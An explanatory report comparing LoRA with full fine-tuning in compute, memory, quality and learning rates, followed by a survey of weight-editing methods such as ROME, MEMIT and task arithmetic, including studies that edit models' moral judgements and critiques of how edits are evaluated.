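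Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first step. A can't start at zero as well, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, then

gradient for B = (α/r) · GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) · BᵀG

If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. When only B starts at zero, the first training step changes B, and A starts to change at the second step.

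Dividing by r keeps the early changes about the same size at any rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, treats BA as a sum of r terms, one for each column of B and its matching row of A. Each term has the same expected change in the first training step, so dividing the sum by r gives an average that doesn't grow with the rank. The early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their software ignore the rank.

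After training, a developer can compute BA once and add it to W, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than the original. Keeping A and B separate instead lets one server run many adapters on the same base model.

### Two thirds of the arithmetic, not one third

For each token and weight matrix W, full fine-tuning computes Wx in the forward pass, then Wᵀg and the weight gradient g·xᵀ in the backward pass. If W is n × n, each product takes n² multiply-adds, for a total of 3n².

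LoRA never changes W, so it can skip g·xᵀ. It still needs the other two products. A and B contain nr numbers each and need all three products, which adds 6nr. The total is

2n² + 6nr, against 3n² for full fine-tuning

The ratio is 2/3 + 2r/n, where r is the adapter's rank and n is the matrix's width. For a matrix 4,096 wide at rank 16, it is 0.674. The saving shrinks as the rank rises and disappears at r = n/6, or about 683 for this matrix.

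Training adapters instead of all N weights of a model reduces the computation per token from about 6N FLOPs to 4N, plus 6 for each adapter weight. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, reaches nearly the same figure by counting LoRA's backward pass as equal to its forward pass. At the same number of FLOPs per second, the 20-minute run on 10 million tokens would take a little over 13 minutes. If the trainer recomputes each layer to save memory, the reduction is a quarter instead of a third.

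Some papers estimate that LoRA takes about one third of the compute of full fine-tuning. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which trains the effect of a steering vector into a model's weights, counts one forward pass through the base model plus three times the adapter's forward pass, or n² + 6nr. This count leaves out Wᵀg, the product that carries the gradient back through the frozen weights. An adapter in the fifth of 32 layers needs a gradient that has passed back through the 27 layers above it, and each of those layers has to compute this product. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) treats these products as the main computational burden of training on a phone and runs them on the phone's AI chip.

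LoRA adds some FLOPs to the forward pass as long as A and B are separate from W. Over a whole training step, it still uses fewer FLOPs than full training unless the rank is very high, because it skips the matrix product that computes the gradient of W, which is much larger than the products it adds. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) claims instead that LoRA adds FLOPs in training as well as in use.

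### Memory and time

LoRA's largest practical saving is in memory, because a frozen weight needs only 2 bytes while a trained one needs 18. With rank-16 adapters on all the matrices in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA trains only about 42 million parameters.

| For a model with 8 billion weights | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | 8 billion | 42 million |
| Memory, without activations | 144 GB | 17 GB |
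| FLOPs for 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |

The run now fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion weights would need about 40 such chips for its frozen weights, plus some for the adapters, instead of 360 for full fine-tuning. Activations still take up memory, because the gradient for A depends on each layer's input x.

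Software can also store frozen weights in fewer bits, because they don't need the precision to record small training updates. He et al. note that this makes it possible to tune models with 32 billion weights on a consumer graphics card.

The last row of the table is the least reliable, because it assumes that both methods keep the chip equally busy. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, timed both on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and found that a step took almost the same time, although full fine-tuning did about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Doing less arithmetic saved little time because the chips spent most of each step on something else. They ran at only a few per cent to the low teens of their top speed, partly because the set-up split even the smallest model across all eight.

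LoRA can even be slower than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) measured forward and backward passes on an Nvidia A100 for three models with 0.3 to 1.5 billion weights, and LoRA took between 11% and 47% longer. Ko explains that the chip processes the adapter's small products one after another, in addition to the large ones, so each adds more delay than its small amount of arithmetic would suggest. The test conditions put LoRA at a disadvantage because the models and batches were small and the timings excluded the weight update, where LoRA has far fewer numbers to process.

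Ko trained selected columns of Llama-2-7B's original matrices in only the upper three quarters of the layers, so the backward pass could stop at the lowest trained layer. This took 5 hours 16 minutes, compared with 7 hours 17 minutes for LoRA, and the model scored nearly the same on a general knowledge test (52.0% against 52.2%). Training only the upper half was faster still, but the score fell to 47.1%, close to the untuned model's 45.9%.

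LoRA may also need more training steps. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on logic problems of increasing depth until it could reliably look 128 steps ahead. Full fine-tuning took 27,575 training steps, while LoRA took 43,125 at rank 8 and 31,200 at rank 64. By their count, LoRA used less computation, 0.95 times as much as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times as much at rank 64. But on a machine like O'Neill's, where steps take equally long, the rank-8 run would take about 1.6 times as long as full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the ratios are rough.

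### How close the results come in supervised training

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They used two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. They measured loss instead of benchmark scores, which are noisier.

At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. At low ranks, LoRA kept up for a while and then learned more slowly, and it fell behind sooner at lower ranks. The researchers think this happens because the adapter runs out of capacity to store the information in the data.

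A rough calculation supports this idea. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and they estimate that typical text takes at most about 1 bit per token to memorise. Baseten (2025), a company that tunes models for customers, trained adapters to write clinical notes, using up to 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each. Memorising all of that output would take at most about 30 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-4 adapter on a model like Llama-3.1-8B could store about 21 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter about 42 million. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. The close match between the calculation and the result may be partly luck, because learning a task should take much less capacity than memorising every example.

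How well LoRA can replace full fine-tuning depends on the amount of training data. Thinking Machines found LoRA adequate for the small and medium datasets typical of post-training, but agreed with earlier studies that it falls behind full fine-tuning on datasets as large as those used in pretraining.

Thinking Machines also found that, in some tests, averaging the gradient over a large batch of examples at each step hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not fix this. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training at a batch size of 32, but it persisted at larger batch sizes. The likely reason is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the weakness matters mainly to people who want large batches for speed.

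The placement of the adapters also matters. The original LoRA paper of 2021 recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which control how tokens use information from one another. Thinking Machines got much better results by adapting the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128 did better than adapters on the attention matrices at rank 256, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones didn't improve the results further. Some older reports that LoRA does worse than full training may therefore come from putting the adapters in the wrong place.

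O'Neill and colleagues, who also work at Baseten, ran a larger comparison and found that full fine-tuning did slightly but consistently better than LoRA. They tuned nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples from each and LoRA at rank 64. They tried two batch sizes, giving 72 matched pairs of runs, and full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in every pair.

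The differences were tiny, however. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the base model, while training only 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. At the recommended settings, the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. With a gap of 0.008, the fully tuned model typically gives the right token a probability less than 1% higher, such as 0.504 instead of 0.5. In an experiment on longer training, O'Neill and colleagues scored the answers with the customers' own tests, and LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

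Thinking Machines described the two methods as performing the same, but a gap this small would be easy to miss in its plots. A higher rank probably wouldn't close the gap. In O'Neill's separate test of ranks, raising the rank from 64 to 128 doubled the adapter's size but lowered the loss by less than 0.001. For someone who wants to control a model's behaviour with a few thousand examples, the adapter's slightly lower quality is a weak reason to choose full fine-tuning. The study doesn't show whether the gap stays this small with much larger datasets, where the adapter's limited capacity should matter more.

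### Finding LoRA's learning rate

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but the two studies got different results for how much higher. Thinking Machines searched on 14 models and estimated that the best rate for LoRA is 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate was usually 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 33.

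The disagreement is smaller than it looks. O'Neill's team tested learning rates about a factor of three apart, so the next ratio they could have found below 33 was 10. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, while O'Neill's team gradually lowered it until the end of the run, which makes a higher starting rate safer. When O'Neill's team tried a constant rate with LoRA, the results were much worse at 0.001 and about equal at 0.0003. If full fine-tuning's best rate stayed the same, a LoRA rate of 0.0003 would give a ratio of 10. O'Neill's team also used short runs, some with only about 80 steps, and Thinking Machines suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under 100 steps.

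Nobody has a good theory of the ratio. Thinking Machines derived a formula that predicts it as the width of the model's hidden states divided by 2α, which gives 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. The formula also predicts that the ratio grows with the size of the model, but the measured ratio did not.

A developer needs the learning rate itself more than the ratio. Thinking Machines had needed different formulas for Llama and Qwen, but O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 was close to the best LoRA rate for both families at every size. Using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each case. It was also the best of the rates tried in 13 of 16 cases on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, which they had not used to find the rule. At 0.003, some runs became unstable, especially on the larger models.

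This is a much better result than for DPO, where settings copied from small models could be the worst choice for large ones. Supervised training with LoRA may therefore need little or no search for good settings. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a given model, dataset and method, runs with a lower loss on held-out examples tended to do better on the customers' tests. A developer who does search can therefore use this loss to choose a learning rate, although doing so worked badly for DPO.

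A badly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 runs per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. For one of their two models, they then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the difference fell within a margin they had set in advance as too small to matter. In more than 3,000 experiments with 20 improved versions of LoRA, He and colleagues found that learning rate mattered more than the other settings, and that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of them.

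### Similar scores from different weights

Two models can get the same score and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) examined this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The strongest parts account for most of what the matrix does.

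"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to the model's weight matrices, called intruder dimensions. Weakening these dimensions after training made the models much better at predicting pretraining text again, with little loss on the new task. This shows that intruder dimensions cause much of LoRA's forgetting, though LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning overall. When a developer tunes one model on several tasks in a row, intruder dimensions accumulate and LoRA tends to do worse.

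Equal accuracy on the trained task therefore does not show that LoRA and full fine-tuning are interchangeable. For a single round of tuning, the difference between them may matter little or even favour LoRA. It matters more to a developer who plans to keep updating the same model.

### Reinforcement learning with very few trained numbers

In reinforcement learning, even the smallest ordinary adapter can match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and found that LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. Results were similar for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on a larger, harder set.

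They had expected this because a scored attempt carries little information. The update for one attempt is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The model wrote the attempt, so the gradient contains no information about which answers are right. Only the advantage depends on the score, and a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. A written example of 1,000 tokens can carry about 1,000 bits.

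In Thinking Machines' main experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt gives at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million numbers, far more than it needs to store that information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, made 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training. The argument applies to methods like GRPO that learn only from a final score. It shows only that the adapter can hold enough information, so experiments are needed to show that training can find the right numbers.

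*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that can train far fewer numbers than a rank-1 adapter. It takes the two strongest parts of each weight matrix and recombines them according to a few fixed random patterns. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and all layers can share the same strengths. A Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning with GRPO changed just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers gave 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning gave 95% and supervised training gave 84%.

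The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the untuned model. The score is 76% in the text and figures, which makes the gain 15 points. In the main table, the untuned model scores 88.2% and the model with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points. The same table lists 76.0% as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights. If 88.2% is correct, supervised training with 13 numbers made the model worse. The table's baselines come from another team's study, so different prompts or scoring may explain part of the difference.

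The table's harder tests leave more room for improvement. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the models already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. This fits Verma's finding that reinforcement learning mostly made a model choose more reliably among things it could already do. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they don't show that training a few numbers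 could teach a model a new subject or a consistent way of refusing requests.

Training 13 parameters instead of 42 million hardly reduces the computation, because the model must still generate every attempt and the gradient must still pass back through billions of frozen weights. It also saves little memory, since the larger adapter already took up only a small part of the total memory.

However, a developer can tune so few numbers without computing gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned TinyLoRA's numbers with a program that tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting. They compared this search with GRPO on ten models from four families, again only on mathematics. With up to four trained numbers, the search generally matched or exceeded GRPO's gains while using about 30% of its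 FLOPs. It needed no more memory than running the model, so all the models with 7 to 8 billion weights fitted on a 24-gigabyte card.

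## Can a behaviour be changed by calculating a weight edit instead of training?

A developer can calculate a weight change that makes a model give a new answer to one question, using roughly a thousandth of the computation of a small fine-tuning run. Such edits look nearly perfect in the usual tests, but in ordinary question answering the best methods succeed a little more than half the time. To reduce a broad habit such as toxic language, a developer can instead subtract the weight changes of a model trained to show that habit, which still requires some training.

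### A layer as a store of keys and values

Locate-then-edit methods look for the layer that supplies a fact and then solve an equation for a change to one matrix in it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for that layer in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, by running each prompt three times. In the first run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but replaced one hidden state with its value from the first run. If that restored the answer, the state must carry information about the fact.

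Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed much more to this effect than attention did.

A feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first helps turn the token's hidden state into a list of numbers k, and the second, W, turns k into the layer's output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and Wk as the value stored under it, which contains what the model recalls about the subject. Changing a fact then means changing W so that the same key retrieves a new value v. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), uses this formula:

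W′ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The vector v − Wk is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v. The matrix C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over many other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common among those keys. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

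In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself. The edit should make the key (1, 0) retrieve (1, 1). The gap is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the denominator is 1, and the formula adds the first number of any key to the second number of its value:

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
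| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with the edited key, so its value unintentionally receives 0.6 of the change.

The matrix C can reduce this spillover but not eliminate it. If (0.6, 0.8) were an extremely common key, the formula would multiply the gap by a row close to (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The common key would keep its value, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, but the value of (0, 1) would shrink to (0, 0.25). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so keys can overlap less, but the keys of similar subjects can still overlap.

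### What one edit takes and what it achieves

To get k, ROME's software averages the keys produced when the subject's name follows each of 50 short random openings. To get v, it puts a trial vector in place of the layer's output and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". ROME therefore includes a short training loop, but the loop trains only this vector, and the weights change once, at the end.

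Editing methods often need no more than 20 to 40 gradient steps, according to Hase and colleagues. Suppose an edit takes 40 steps, each using 20 texts of 20 tokens, for a total of 16,000 tokens. A model with N = 8 billion frozen weights needs about 4N FLOPs per token, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs in total. At the speed assumed for the 20-minute fine-tuning run, that takes just over a second. A real edit takes longer because such small batches leave a chip partly idle and the software also has to estimate C once for the layer.

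Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer changed the target statement just as reliably, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

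These scores measure only whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than another answer, which is easier than writing the right answer. An edit also works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the landmark of a different city doesn't change what it answers when asked for that city's landmark, so the developer has to make a second edit. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for editing models on a large scale.

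### Writing many facts in one calculation

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, extends the idea to a whole batch of facts. The new keys become the columns of a matrix K, and the gaps between wanted and current values become the columns of a matrix R. The change to W is

Δ = R · Kᵀ · (C₀ + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ represents the older memories. It is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit protects them. ROME stores the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new memories. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT gives (1, 0) the value (1, 0.5), halfway to the target.

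MEMIT also spreads its edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits six layers, starting with the lowest. It calculates the first layer's edit to close one sixth of the gap, the next to close one fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to close the rest. MEMIT measures the gap again after each edit because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it.

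After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model produced 96.7% of the new answers in the MEMIT paper's test, and 89.7% when the questions were rephrased. Fine-tuning reached 69.6% on the original questions, and ROME, which edited one fact after another, reached 21.0%. MEMIT is still used as a standard example of a calculated weight edit, for instance in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

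### Adding and subtracting trained behaviours

ROME and MEMIT need a subject from which to compute a key. "Answer politely" has no subject, since it should apply to every prompt. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced, suits such broad behaviours better. It starts from a diff vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model:

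τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

The developer then sets the weights to θ_base + λτ. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, while λ = 0.5 changes this weight to 0.515. Setting λ = −1 changes it to 0.47 and pushes the model away from the trained behaviour. The method also works on a LoRA adapter, where the diff vector τ is the product of the thin matrices multiplied by the adapter's scaling factor.

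To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on highly toxic internet comments. They then computed the diff vector and subtracted a multiple of it from the base model. They sampled 1,000 outputs from each version and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
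|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic diff vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained to make toxic text less likely | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtracting the vector did better on both measures than training the model directly on clean comments. Training the model to lower the probability of toxic text removed toxic outputs only by making the model unusable. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

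The subtraction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, but a developer must first fine-tune a model to get the diff vector. The developer can then try many strengths λ without further training, although each needs testing, and can combine vectors that other people have published for the same base model. In image classification, adding two vectors gave a model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. Adding all eight of the researchers' vectors gave 91.2%.

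Adding vectors works best when they are nearly orthogonal. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the effects of weight changes do not simply add up, so combining two vectors can produce behaviour that neither produces alone.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) later found that subtracting the whole toxic vector could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its performance on other tasks. A model fine-tuned on toxic text also learns things that any fine-tuned model learns, and the subtraction removes those too. The researchers therefore compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, some trained on physics books or Roman novels, and removed the shared part from it. Subtracting only the remainder lowered toxicity and preserved accuracy in reasoning and general knowledge. However, this method is less convenient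 because it requires several other fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

### Editing moral judgements

Some researchers have applied fact-editing methods to ethical choices by replacing the subject of a fact with an action or situation. For *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) used GPT-4 to help write more than 1,200 such edits, based on four ethical theories. They started with 30 broad actions for each theory and expanded each action into ten specific ones. One edit makes the model complete a sentence about cheating in an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty", and another changes the judgement on confessing a mistake from "accountability" to "self-incrimination".

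The edits deliberately make the model's moral judgements stranger. Ripa and Davies reason that models already answer most moral questions sensibly, and that a method able to overturn those answers should also be able to make the corrections people want. They compare ROME with LoRA, ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that leave the base model's weights unchanged, mainly on GPT-2 XL. They count an edit as reliable if the new judgement becomes the model's most likely completion. This tests word choice, but a model that completes a sentence about cheating with "creativity" might still refuse to help a student cheat.

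Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, come closer to testing conduct. They collected 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In some, the edit changes which of two actions the model would take in a dilemma, and in the others it changes how the model judges an action. They edited nine open models towards both good and bad behaviour, using ROME, a short fine-tuning run called FT-M, and an instruction in the prompt. ROME and FT-M were more effective than the instruction, and in further tests LoRA and MEMIT did about as well as those two.

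Huang and colleagues found that a single edit also changed how often the models gave the morally right answer in other scenarios. Judgements about justice and virtue shifted most easily, while those about duties were more stable. These wider changes are useful to someone who wants to change a model's general character from one example, but they conflict with a main argument for editing, which is its precision. Ripa and Davies list precision among editing's potential advantages over training on human feedback, because editing could change particular judgements without side effects elsewhere.

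The harmful shifts are also harder to interpret than the beneficial ones. If a model gives fewer right answers after a malicious edit, the edit may have made its values generally worse, or it may just have damaged the model. A rise in right answers after a benevolent edit is better evidence of a general moral shift.

ROME and FT-M require access to a model's weights, so Huang and colleagues could test 20 proprietary models only with instructions in the prompt. They found that newer models and those trained to reason were better at resisting harmful instructions.

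### Why 96% became 38.5%

The high scores for factual edits depend heavily on how researchers test them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For each question a model had answered wrongly, they made one edit to a fresh copy of the model to correct the answer, then asked the question again. The average success rate was about 96% under the usual editing tests, but under the usual rules for question answering it was 38.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat.

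Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and, for simplicity, each name is one token. An edited model that wrongly begins with "Albert" would normally continue with "Einstein". With teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before asking for the next token, then supplies "Conrad" before asking for the last. The model may get both right and score two out of three, although on its own it would have named the wrong physicist.

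The usual tests also cut the model's answer to the length of the correct answer. One edited model, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A tester who read only the first words would mark it correct. Other edited models kept repeating the right name or went on to irrelevant facts.

Yang and colleagues measured each of these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Arranged as a series of changes, each added to those above it, their results are:

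| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add an ordinary instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Count only answers that a language model judges correct | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model finish its answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step causes the largest drop, 18 to 23 points. Many edited models therefore produce the new fact but then spoil the answer by generating more text. That is still a failure for the user, but it might be easier to fix than a fact that the edit never added to the model. Better control over when the model stops could recover some of the loss.

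The average of 38.5% is also a harsh summary of methods that change existing weights. It includes GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in added modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%:

| Method, on Llama-2-7B-chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Short fine-tuning run | 61.1% |
| ROME | Calculated change to one layer | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Calculated change to several layers | 55.2% |
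| MEND | A second network predicts the change | 33.3% |

FT-M, the simplest method, performed best, though not on every model. ROME beat it by 69.1% to 56.0% on Llama-3-8B, and the two were almost level on Mistral-7B. But on rephrased questions, FT-M was slightly to clearly better than ROME in all three models. In ordinary use, then, calculating an edit has no consistent advantage in quality over a few steps of training. These figures are for single edits, and repeated edits to the same model damage it much more.

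Results on medical questions are similar. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions that a model got wrong on its own but right when given a reference text. A single ROME edit corrected between 23% and 50% of them, depending on the model and the exam. Out of six methods, LoRA had the highest success rate in three of the six comparisons, and AlphaEdit, a newer calculated method, did in the other three.

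Chen and colleagues also asked the models off-topic questions that they had answered correctly before the edit. After a ROME edit, the models got 37% to 44% of them wrong. Yang and colleagues, however, found only minor side effects from single edits. The difference may come from the questions. Some of the loss in the medical test could also be chance, because the researchers had selected only questions with a perfect score beforehand.

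Common tests for side effects are also flawed, because they check whether the edited model gives a listed correct answer to an unrelated question, even if it never gave that answer before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, the source of MEMIT's 10,000 facts. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the listed answer on only about 33% of them.

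With teacher forcing, the unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% where it did not. Because this measure hardly separates known facts from unknown ones, it cannot reliably show whether an edit has erased a fact. Liu and colleagues propose instead comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, without reference to a correct answer.

### What else should change when one belief does?

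An edit can pass every test on the sentence it targets and still leave open how related beliefs should change. Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody knows the right answer. If a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, this could imply that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. An edit adding the fact that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the model's estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

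An edit request is usually a sentence with no source or context. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so. A developer may want the model to accept any correction from its owner but resist false claims from users, and the standard task does not distinguish between these cases.

It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. A language model learns from text by many authors and can imitate people who disagree, so an edit may change its answers when it imitates one person but not another. A model can also express confidence in two ways. It can give the answer "*Cowboy Carter*" a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability near 100% to a sentence saying it is 80% sure. Editing the answer's probability may leave the written statement of confidence unchanged.

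Perhaps the deepest problem is that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and later training uses a fixed set of judgements. Using a few gradient steps to make the title of a singer's new album more likely resembles further training on next-token prediction, so there is little reason to expect it to make the model rationally update everything else it has learned about the singer.

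To measure the gap, Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens about invented facts, in which some properties make others likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They used invented facts so that the right consequences of each change would be known, and calculated these ideal answers with a statistical model that counts the same facts and applies Bayes' rule. They then changed single facts in the language model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

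The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly. When the edit should also have changed a second fact, the model got that fact right only 1% of the time. In one example, the edit changed the university where a woman had studied, but the model still gave her most likely occupation as film producer rather than politician. The model also did not treat the statement that the new fact "is true" as correct.

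The result is stark, but it comes from a very small model that had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also tested only one editing method, though they cite evidence that it is competitive with ROME.

This is the only paper that Wang and colleagues cite for their criticisms of tuning on computation, scale and transfer, and it supports them unevenly. According to the paper, the computation needed for edits becomes a burden only when a developer needs a great many of them. The paper also criticises studies that compare editing methods without holding computation equal, but this does not show that edits need a lot of computation. On scale, it increases the number of edits but does not test larger models. Its only evidence on transfer is the 1% figure, which concerns related facts in the same model.

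Hase and colleagues still think editing is worth pursuing, because models will need to learn new facts after training and people need some control over a model's individual beliefs. They disagree with Pinter and Elhadad, who argued in 2023 that language models are poor stores of editable knowledge and that developers should consider updating a separate collection of documents instead. Hase and colleagues call for tests with a known right answer, so that researchers can at least see whether methods are improving.

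They also object that most tests change true answers into false ones, whereas developers mainly want to correct errors, which earlier work found harder. This objection does not apply to QAEdit and the medical tests, which use only questions that the model had got wrong.

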